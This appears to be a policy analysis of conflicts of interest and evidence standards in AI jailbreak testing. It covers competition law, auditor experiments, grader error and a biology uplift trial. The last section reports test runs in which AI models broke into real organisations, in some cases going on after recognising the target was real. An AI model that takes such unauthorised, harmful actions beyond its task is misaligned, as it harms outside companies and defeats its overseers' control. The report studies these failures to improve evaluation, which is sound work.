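Amazon's conduct is slightly more informative. It told Anthropic about the bypass promptly, and Jassy said he was worried about every lab's models. A company trying to harm one competitor had little reason to do either. But Moussouris names only Anthropic models in her description of Amazon's paper. A tester that wanted to look impartial would have run the same prompts on its own models and reported the results.

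### What the competition authorities found

In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether Amazon's partnership with Anthropic amounted to a merger. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) records that Amazon had the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, and to raise concerns with them. The CMA said that such rights, and a developer's dependence on one supplier of computing power, could each contribute to "material influence", the lowest level of control that counts under British merger law.

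The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. It had no power to go further because Anthropic's British turnover was below £70 million and the two companies did not together supply 25% of any product or service in the country. Amazon, which denied having such influence, welcomed the CMA's decision as "acknowledging its lack of jurisdiction", according to The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. The decision is therefore not proof that the relationship is harmless. The published decision also contains no finding of a structural conflict between Amazon's roles, although the aicentral newsletter says the authority noted one.

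The FTC staff also described how these partnerships work, drawing on internal documents they used the agency's legal powers to obtain from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to public reports, Google invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI. So two more of the companies drafting the jailbreak severity scale had money in a developer whose models would be graded on it.

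The staff described the investments as partly circular, since the developers had to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud. They also found that cloud partners, which were building their own models, could see sensitive information about the developers' models, training methods, finances and customers. In one document, a cloud company noted that its partner still felt a "competitive threat" from it. Another document contained a warning that cloud companies might be "cloning" their partners' research. The published version hides who wrote these remarks.

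This access could make a cloud host a better tester than most outsiders, but it also gives a competitor an advantage. The FTC's staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and two of its commissioners dissented in part, one of them in the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). Neither authority looked at whether the partnerships affect safety testing.

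### Paid evaluators, donors and security vendors

Accenture has a more straightforward conflict. In December 2025 the consulting firm and Anthropic announced a partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude to help clients adopt it. Accenture earns money when companies use Claude, and it may also judge whether Claude is safe through the evaluation business that Kalkar and colleagues mention. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict when it audited Enron while also selling it consulting services. If Accenture also evaluates OpenAI's models, it will be judging its partner's main competitor.

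Nonprofit evaluators have less direct ties to AI companies, through donors who invest in the companies and staff who used to work at them. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were environmental groups with similar ties. He anticipates the objection that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, but says the structure still damages public trust. Such transfers also raise a practical concern, because a charity that holds shares in an AI company has less to give away if a bad test result lowers the share price.

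The direction of this bias is less obvious than Bak-Coleman suggests. Many of these donors give because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, so finding a danger might please them more than missing one. An evaluator could feel both pressures, and they won't necessarily cancel out.

Ties between evaluators also matter. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. That would be a reason not to rely on either group alone to check the other's work, though it is not evidence of either group's attitude to AI companies.

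Security vendors have the opposite incentive from hired auditors. Cisco's finding that DeepSeek's R1 performed poorly, for example, was good publicity for Cisco's security products. The finding is convincing mainly because anyone can download R1's weights and repeat the test. A vendor that keeps both its prompts and its scoring method secret deserves much less trust.

### When rivals test each other

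In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models, and they published the results on August 27. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards so that filters would not interrupt the tests. The tests therefore measured the models' behavior, including their trained refusals, but not all the safeguards a customer would have encountered.

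Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drug synthesis and bioweapons. It also said o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. OpenAI found that Claude followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but was less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini.

Both companies published some results favorable to the other, and these are the most credible because a company gains little by inventing them. The criticisms may be accurate too, but they are more open to bias. Each company had developed its tests while working on its own models and had probably already fixed many of the weaknesses those tests could find, so a rival's model would tend to do worse even if both companies were honest. Anthropic acknowledged that the results were not exact like-for-like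 comparisons.

The two companies also had reasons to be polite, since each knew that the other was testing it at the same time and both had agreed to take part. None of the models was awaiting release, so a bad result could not delay a launch. The exercise shows that rivals can test each other usefully by agreement, but it gives little evidence of how a company would behave if it could get a competitor's new product suspended.

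Medicine has better evidence on how competitors test each other's products. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other, most of them sponsored by a drug company. In 90% of the sponsored trials, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. These results cannot all be right, since different companies' trials found different drugs to be best. The reviewers pointed to the doses compared and the way the results were presented, among other choices, as possible reasons. A company that tests a rival's AI model makes similar choices when it picks the tasks, the settings and the number of attempts.

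### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on hired auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where each industrial plant chose and paid its own auditor for a yearly audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement, as described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

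Gujarat already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams every two years and could disqualify dishonest ones, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them at all.

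The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system with four parts:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, chosen at random.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' readings earned more. Pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

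At plants under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. The new system made such false reports 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. The problem was therefore largely in how plants hired auditors, and fixing it did not require finding more honest ones.

The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to receive severe penalties. Better audits seem to have worked because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

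The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay alone would let auditors keep the extra money, and checks alone would still give them a reason to seem lenient to future clients. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they checked.

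### Who pays for bond ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

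Before 1974, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, and only bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating received it. Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so a general improvement in the bond market does not explain the change.

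Higher ratings from issuer-paid agencies could partly reflect better information, since an issuer that pays an agency may also tell it more. Another economist found that the more optimistic issuer-paid ratings predicted higher future profits. Agencies that charged issuers also became relatively better at predicting defaults. Favourable AI evaluations may likewise partly reflect better information, because the evaluator a developer trusts often gets the most access.

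Ownership seems to matter too. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied two large shareholders that together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P to bonds of companies in which those shareholders had important investments, and the difference grew with the size and duration of the investment. Kedia and colleagues do not say that the shareholders asked for better ratings, but the result supports Bak-Coleman's concern that a backer's other investments can influence an evaluator.

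### What carries over to AI testing

AI developers choose and often pay their evaluators, as Gujarat's plants did with their auditors and issuers did with S&P, so the same incentive probably has some effect in AI. Some of the audit firms in Gujarat reported honestly under one set of rules and less honestly under another. An evaluator's staff may well have integrity, as its defenders often argue, but the Gujarat result suggests that this is not enough to make its reports reliable.

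The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI testing. Gujarat's auditors had little public reputation to protect, and many were selling reports for less than the cost of doing the work. METR and UK AISI publish detailed reports under their own names, and other researchers would notice a crude falsification. A lenient AI evaluator is more likely to choose an easier list of tasks or write a gentle summary.

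Red-team results are also harder to check than pollution measurements. A second inspector can measure the same pollutant at the same outlet and expect a similar number, but a second red team may find a jailbreak that the first missed simply because it tried a different idea. Changes to the model between the two tests can also spoil the comparison, so a difference between two red teams is weak evidence that either was dishonest. There is also no legal limit for jailbreaks comparable to the limit for a pollutant.

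The Gujarat trial and the S&P study cover testers who want to please the company they judge, so they don't measure how much a competitor exaggerates. The drug trials are more relevant to competitors, but their sponsors were mostly trying to make their own products look good. Amazon's case is unusual because Amazon published nothing and privately warned a government about a company it partly owned.

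### Rivals and antitrust law

A developer that loses sales after a rival's warning might bring an antitrust lawsuit, but in the United States the suit would probably fail because of the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truck operators sued a group of railroads that had campaigned for laws against trucking. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, does not forbid companies to seek government action, even if they hope it will damage their competitors. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this protection to contacts with executive officials, such as Jassy's call to Bessent.

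The doctrine has an exception for a "sham", in which a company uses the government's procedures to harass a competitor and does not want the result it asks for. In 1993 the Supreme Court set out a two-part test for lawsuits. The court first decides whether the case is so baseless that no reasonable litigant could expect to win. If it is, the court then considers whether the motive was to interfere with a competitor's business. Amazon's warning could hardly count as baseless, since Anthropic agreed that the bypass worked and the government acted on the warning.

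A rival that deliberately faked a jailbreak would have weaker legal protection, though the outcome could still depend on where it sent the report. Courts tolerate false statements less in formal proceedings than in political lobbying, and a phone call to a minister looks more like lobbying, so the least formal way to report a competitor may have the strongest protection. But a company that learns about a flaw as a business partner may still have contractual duties of confidentiality, and the doctrine might not excuse a breach.

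Companies have less protection when they write safety standards together. *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned an association whose electrical code many American states and cities adopted as law. When the association considered approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and vote against it at the annual meeting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastic conduit maker sued, and the Supreme Court rejected the steel companies' claim to immunity because the association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the result.

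The jailbreak severity scales, like the electrical code in *Allied Tube*, are private standards that interested companies help to write. The decision does not bar Amazon, Google and Microsoft from doing so. The court accepted that private standards can benefit consumers if they rest on expert judgement and the procedure prevents interested companies from biasing the result. The antitrust risk would come from writing a criterion to make one competitor's safeguards look bad, or from agreeing not to sell models that received a poor grade. Asking CAISI to adopt the scales would be ordinary petitioning, which the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects.

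Antitrust law therefore gives companies an incentive to let outsiders vote on the standards and to publish their reasons. It does almost nothing about a biased warning that a company sends only to the government.

### Disclosure, pooled money, assignment and recusal

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Bak-Coleman quotes a test from METR's policy, in which staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less.

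Disclosure doesn't make the tester less biased, however, and may make the bias worse. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this gave more exaggerated advice than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. In June, Amazon's ties to Anthropic were public knowledge, and Sacks treated them as a reason to trust the warning.

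Pooled funding changes evaluators' incentives. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fee on AI companies, with a separate administrator to choose and pay the evaluators. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict or lacked a qualification, but it could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

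Companies in other industries already help fund their own oversight. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their medicines. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, but the board still relies on the company for more money. A voluntary fund for AI testing would likewise depend on developers continuing to contribute. Even a compulsory fund would leave some conflicts of interest, because evaluators would still need developers to give them proper access.

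Random assignment deals with the choice of auditor more directly. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas perhaps only a few organisations can properly test whether a model helps with biological weapons. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a committee choose from the qualified candidates by competition or rotation. Drawing lots instead would leave less room for lobbying. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and these would also suit AI developers, whose internal systems are complicated.

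Recusal is the most useful remedy for investors and rivals, because it lets them contribute evidence without judging it. Amazon could report a bypass and hand over its prompts and outputs, but take no part in grading the finding or advising on a penalty. Anthropic could explain why it considered the finding minor, but someone else would decide how serious it was. Recusal would exclude some expertise from the grading, and in a small field a strict rule could leave nobody qualified to do it.

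For paid evaluators, the evidence favours changing who chooses and pays them, provided that someone also checks their work. Disclosing an evaluator's stake is useful mainly because it helps a regulator decide which results to repeat first.

### A trial that could settle part of the argument

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like the one in Gujarat on AI evaluators, but it would be feasible. The main difficulty is knowing how many weaknesses a tester should have found. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution, in which whoever commissions the work secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A government institute could do this by weakening some copies of a model's safeguards and leaving others unchanged.

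The organisers would then randomly divide the tests into four groups. In two groups the developer would choose and pay the tester, while in the other two a central fund would pay the same fee and draw the tester by lot. Within each pair, testers in one group would know that somebody might check their work, and testers in the other would not. Every tester would have the same time and access. This design would separate the effect of payment and assignment from the effect of checking, which the Gujarat trial could not do. Ideally, each testing organisation would work in several groups, so that differences in skill between organisations did not affect the comparison.

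The main measure would be the share of planted weaknesses that testers included in their final reports. Specialists would also grade the severity of each finding without knowing who wrote the report, to check whether hired testers understated it. Teams from rival developers could test the same copies, and their reports on copies with no planted weaknesses would show how often these teams raised false alarms.

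The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose that hired testers failed to report 29% of the planted weaknesses and the new rules cut this to 6%, a fall as large as Gujarat's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the organisers would need about 40 independent tests in each group. If the effect were half as big, they would need about 200 in each. The few leading developers could supply enough copies, but the existing evaluators would struggle to do that many tests quickly. A first trial could use short tests of a few hours each, but the results might not apply to a full audit.

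Such a trial would show whether payment makes evaluators lenient and whether rivals exaggerate the flaws they are told to look for, but not how rivals behave when they can choose which models to test and which results to report. To learn that, companies would have to register each test of a competitor's model before starting it, run the same test on their own models, and report both results.

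## How sure a finding must be before anyone acts on it

An evaluator with no stake in the result can still get it wrong. In June, the US government imposed export controls mainly because of one company's test, about a day after Andy Jassy's warning. More checking would have given officials better evidence, but Fable 5 would have stayed on sale in the meantime.

How much checking a finding needs depends on what it claims. A single working jailbreak proves that a bypass exists, and someone can confirm that by running it again. Claims that a jailbreak gives attackers something new, or that one model is less safe than another, are comparisons. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evidence often doesn't support such claims. It focuses on the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer.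 Its authors all work for Microsoft, which sells AI models and has some interest in making these claims harder to prove, but much of their argument is arithmetic that anyone can check.

### The exact version

A tester should first record exactly which model and safeguards they attacked, so that nobody blames one product for another's flaw. Fable 5 had at least three sets of safeguards in its first three months, and two of the firms that tested its safeguards before launch used a different model to do it. The tester should also record the settings, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question) and how much randomness the model uses in choosing words.

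The record should also list which safeguards were on. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) separates them into three kinds in its principles:

- System safeguards stop a person who has access to the model from getting harmful help.
- Access safeguards keep attackers from getting access at all.
- Maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time.

When a developer promises not to close a tester's account, the tester avoids some of the access safeguards, so the result may overstate what someone without that promise could do.

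### Repeat runs

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can fail nine times and work on the tenth. Repeat runs show whether a result was luck. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries, and about a 98% chance in 392 tries.

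Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison of two jailbreaks on one of Meta's Llama 2 models. Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, while an older automated attack by Zou and colleagues succeeded on 31%. But Huang and colleagues collected 392 answers per request with their own method and picked the most promising, while they collected only one per request with the older attack. The difference in success rates could come entirely from the number of tries.

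Chouldechova and her co-authors also put 160 requests to a smaller Llama 2 model, 50 times each, without any jailbreak. Their grader counted at least one answer as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader. A new jailbreak should have to do better than plain repetition before anyone treats it as a discovery.

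A finding that an attack fails needs the same care. Suppose a tester tries an attack 300 times and it never works. If the true success rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so 300 failures rule out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tries. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who also made 300 tries would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester therefore has to make many more tries than the expected attacker would, or find some other reason to think the attack doesn't work.

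These formulas assume that every try has the same chance of success. An average rate of 1% could mean that each request works once in 100 tries, or that one request in 100 always works and the others never do. Repeating a failed request helps the attacker only in the first case. The 2,000 unsuccessful submissions to Fable 5's private bounty came from people with different skills and ideas, so dividing 3 by 2,000 would not give a meaningful upper limit on a skilled attacker's success rate.

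Anthropic said that its repair, a new classifier, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. But if 1% of tries got through at random, someone who made 100 tries would probably get an answer. Anthropic's other claim, that the answers that get through are too vague to help an attacker, therefore matters more than the percentage.

### An independent repeat

A second team, working separately, can catch errors that the first team may repeat every time it runs a test, such as a wrong setting, a misread output or a selective choice of results. Charnock and colleagues point out that this kind of replication requires stable access, meaning that outsiders can still use the tested model after the developer has replaced it. They also warn that usage limits on ordinary accounts may prevent testers from running enough trials for a statistically significant result.

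The second team should use the reported method but choose its own test requests, because a bad list will mislead anyone who uses it. The 160 requests in the repetition experiment came from an earlier study that had presented them as violations of AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and her co-authors read the ten requests in the political category and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The earlier study had reported that jailbreaks succeeded on over 80% of the political requests to two of OpenAI's models, despite the company's ban. Repeating the study faithfully with the same list could have confirmed that figure without showing that the models were unsafe.

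### Comparison with weaker models and ordinary tools

Evaluators can avoid crediting a jailbreak with help that the attacker could get elsewhere by comparing the jailbroken model with the best alternative. The capability gain is the success rate with the jailbroken model minus the success rate with that alternative. The people or AI agents using each need the same tasks, time and number of tries.

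The difference between the two success rates is harder to measure than either rate alone. Suppose testers complete 30 of 50 tasks with the jailbroken model and 25 of 50 with the best alternative. The estimated gain is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +29, so the result is compatible with both no gain and a very large one. To find out which is true, a government would have to ask for several hundred tasks.

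The tasks must also be hard enough that some models fail them. When Anthropic re-tested the Amazon finding, every model it tried reproduced the single exploit demonstration, so that task couldn't show which model was best.

In 2025, UK AISI researchers found a similar problem in tests of scheming, in which a model secretly does things its users don't want. They complained that many of the tests relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions, as Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports. A jailbreak demonstration without a comparison has the same weakness, because it doesn't show what the attacker could have done without the jailbreak.

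### Expert grading

Somebody has to decide whether each answer is harmful. A large test produces thousands of answers, so researchers usually give the job to another AI model, and its mistakes can go in either direction. If the grader catches a share *T* of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *F* of the harmless ones, then on average

reported success rate = *T* × true rate + *F* × (1 − true rate).

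Chouldechova and her co-authors give an example in which jailbreaks succeed 50% of the time on each of two models. The grader is right 80% of the time on both, but it reports a success rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second because it makes different errors on each. It catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second model, it catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones. A regulator who saw only the reported rates would conclude that the second model was less safe.

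*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four automated graders with people on answers from models under attack. When half the answers were harmful and half harmless, the automated graders did little better than chance. In one case, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. The test was harder than everyday grading because the researchers used only answers that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful. That removed most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to grade.

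Graders also miss harmful answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four AI graders on 596 answers that people had already labelled. A model trained for grading caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three small general-purpose models caught 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful answers. Larger models or better instructions might do much better, but a developer could in good faith report a low jailbreak success rate because its grader had missed most of the successful jailbreaks.

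The easiest remedy is to have people label a random sample of the answers. The labels give estimates of *T* and *F*, from which anyone can calculate the true rate as (reported rate − *F*) ÷ (*T* − *F*). In the example above, this gives 50% for both models. The correction works only if the tester estimates *T* and *F* separately for each model and each kind of attack.

However, ordinary labellers can't determine how severe a harmful answer is. Schwinn and colleagues asked theirs to judge whether the model had tried to comply, so an answer could count as harmful even if the code in it didn't run. If a report might lead to a product being withdrawn from the market, a specialist should check whether the answer would work. Ideally, the specialist would review a mix of answers from the jailbroken model and weaker models without knowing which model produced each one.

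### Stated attack effort

Finally, a report should show how much work the attack took by giving the hours spent, the number of tries, the testers' skills, the cost of using the model and any accounts lost. Otherwise, a regulator may treat a jailbreak that needs weeks of expert work like one a novice could manage, or the reverse.

If a jailbreak works on 1% of tries, an attacker needs 100 tries on average, which takes a little over three hours at two minutes each. If the developer closes an account after every tenth suspicious request, the attacker also needs about ten accounts. A criminal gang could probably put up with that, but most casual users would give up. Clymer and colleagues use such estimates of effort to calculate the risk of releasing a model.

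UK AISI's principles also accept tests that run a fixed list of requests against the safeguards. Nobody tries to evade the safeguards in such a test, so it can't show how much effort an attacker would need.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A jailbreak can pass all six checks and still be less useful than it looks, because the attacker has to act on the answers. The best evidence comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates.

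The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together simulate how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI models. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

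Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. That is four people against five, and the difference was well within chance. The AI group did better on some other measures:

- In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group did. The difference just missed statistical significance, but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session.
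- The AI group got further through almost every step of the work, including steps in tasks that few people finished.
- A model that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so it included a slight disadvantage. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

Leading models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, but in the laboratory they often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices couldn't easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to perform the physical steps. The AI group came to see the models as less helpful during the study.

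This is good evidence that a model's answers can be better than what a novice can do with them, but much weaker evidence that the models were safe. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The tasks were simpler than real ones and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The participants were also beginners at using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the models. Hong and his co-authors warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025.

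The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, helped pay for the study and had a representative on its advisory board. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance and say the funders had no authority over the design, so the Forum's involvement is less likely to have influenced the result.

The result also carries over poorly to cyberattacks. In biology, a person has to act on the model's advice, but an AI agent can carry out a cyberattack itself, so the user's lack of skill protects potential victims much less.

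### What one positive check is worth

No check is perfect, and most jailbreak reports are probably not serious, so a positive result can easily be a false alarm. Suppose that 5% of reports are serious, and that a check flags 90% of the serious ones (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the others (its specificity). Only about 32% of the reports it flags would then be serious.

Out of 2,000 reports, 100 are serious. The check flags 90 of those, along with 190 of the 1,900 that are not serious. A flagged report is therefore only 32% likely to be serious, even though the check is right 90% of the time. A second, independent and equally accurate check flags 81 of the 90 and 19 of the 190, so a report that both checks flag is 81% likely to be serious.

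The answer depends heavily on how common serious reports are:

| Share of reports that are serious | After one positive check | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 45% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% |
| 20% | 69% | 95% |

A report from a professional team probably belongs in a lower row of this table than an anonymous social media post, so officials had some reason to take Amazon's warning more seriously than most.

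The second check helps this much only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first, which would not be true of two similar AI graders. Schwinn and colleagues found that graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, and that one grader's accuracy fell as low as 17% on answers that all the others had misjudged. A specialist who tries to use the output is more likely than a second AI grader to catch what the first one missed.

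Requiring two positive checks also means missing more of the serious reports, 19 out of 100 in the illustration compared with 10 for a single check. A government that required all six checks to be positive before acting would rarely overreact, but it would miss some real dangers.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of a false alarm

Whether to act now depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is serious, *W* the harm from waiting for the next check if it is, and *A* the harm from acting now if it isn't. Acting now makes sense if *p* is greater than *A* ÷ (*A* + *W*). This threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal, 10% if waiting would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, and 80% if a false alarm would do four times as much harm as waiting.

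With the 5% figure from the illustration, one positive check would justify a step that requires 10% confidence in the finding, such as blocking one kind of request for a few days. A step that requires 80% confidence would need both checks to be positive, and they would only just be enough. Suspending a product that hundreds of millions of people use seems closer to the second case, unless the possible harm is enormous.

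*W* covers only the harm that happens before the next check is finished. Waiting a day for a check usually does little harm if nobody is using the jailbreak, but a day may be too long if criminals already are. Officials in June could reasonably have worried that others would soon find Amazon's bypass, since Amazon's researchers had needed only two days. But comparing Fable 5 with other models on a handful of known flaws shouldn't have taken long either, and the result would have been useful before everyone lost access.

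A false alarm reduces the developer's sales and deprives defenders of a useful tool, and defenders may take the next warning less seriously. The developer or its customers may also sue. According to Transformer, the testing organisation Apollo Research argued in January 2024 that evaluations would need to be especially trustworthy if companies might fight a decision against release in court. If the evidence is weak, a court could overturn the decision even though the model is dangerous.

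False alarms and missed dangers also harm different people. A false alarm costs the developer money, whereas many of the victims of a missed danger would be strangers to the company. Officials get the blame for an attack but don't lose revenue when a product is suspended. Developers therefore have a reason to demand too much evidence, and officials have a reason to demand too little, so they should agree on a standard before the next report arrives.

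### A graded response

Nobody has to choose between ignoring a report and taking the product off the market. A government and a developer could agree on steps that depend on how severe the finding might be and how well testers have confirmed it. A scale such as CJS could supply the severity. The steps might look like this:

| What testers have established | If it looks minor | If it could be severe |
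|---|---|---|
| Someone has reported a jailbreak | The developer tries to reproduce it in the normal order | The developer tries the same day and tells the government in confidence |
| It works on the current version | The developer schedules a repair | The developer blocks the behaviour temporarily, watches for misuse and gives the method to a second team |
| An independent team has found a real capability gain | The developer repairs it and reassesses the grade | The developer limits the dangerous ability to vetted users, and the government suspends the model only if that fails |

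Each temporary restriction would expire after, say, a week unless the next check supported it, which would give officials a reason to finish the checks. If the developer hadn't tried to reproduce a potentially severe report within a day or two, a government institute would try instead.

An attack already in progress would justify skipping steps. Anthropic has similarly promised to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that someone is using to cripple power grids or banks. Anthropic would still decide whether the severity is confirmed, so a government would probably want the right to trigger the protections itself.

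On the public evidence, Amazon's finding would have belonged in the middle row, because the bypass worked but nobody had shown how much it added to what attackers could already do. Anthropic would have blocked that kind of request for a few days while another team tried the technique on harder targets. Some programmers would have found Fable 5 more annoying, but everyone could have kept using it.

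### Tests that reached real companies

More testing can add risk, because capability tests often run without the safeguards that protect the public. In 2026, several of these tests did real damage. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

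All six involved test environments from Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models for several AI companies. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice network to find a hidden piece of information. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, although Anthropic's instructions described the network as a simulation without internet access.

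- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually identified the company as real in every run, but it didn't stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. It had considered that the internet might be real, then talked itself out of the idea.
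- A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day its review began, and started notifying the organisations four days later. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations it had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, also in an evaluation the same partner had built. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

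Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in a few cases. The firm denied that this was a sandbox escape, in which a model breaks out of a sealed environment. That distinction is fair for the incidents Anthropic described, where the models already had internet access, but they still attacked outside companies.

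Anthropic similarly describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That explanation is convincing for the open connection but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after identifying a real target. Anthropic has an interest in the milder interpretation, and it was arranging for METR to review the transcripts independently.

These incidents give more reason to doubt that the biology trial's results apply to cyberattacks, because the models broke in using basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, with no human attacker guiding them.

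### Running the checks safely

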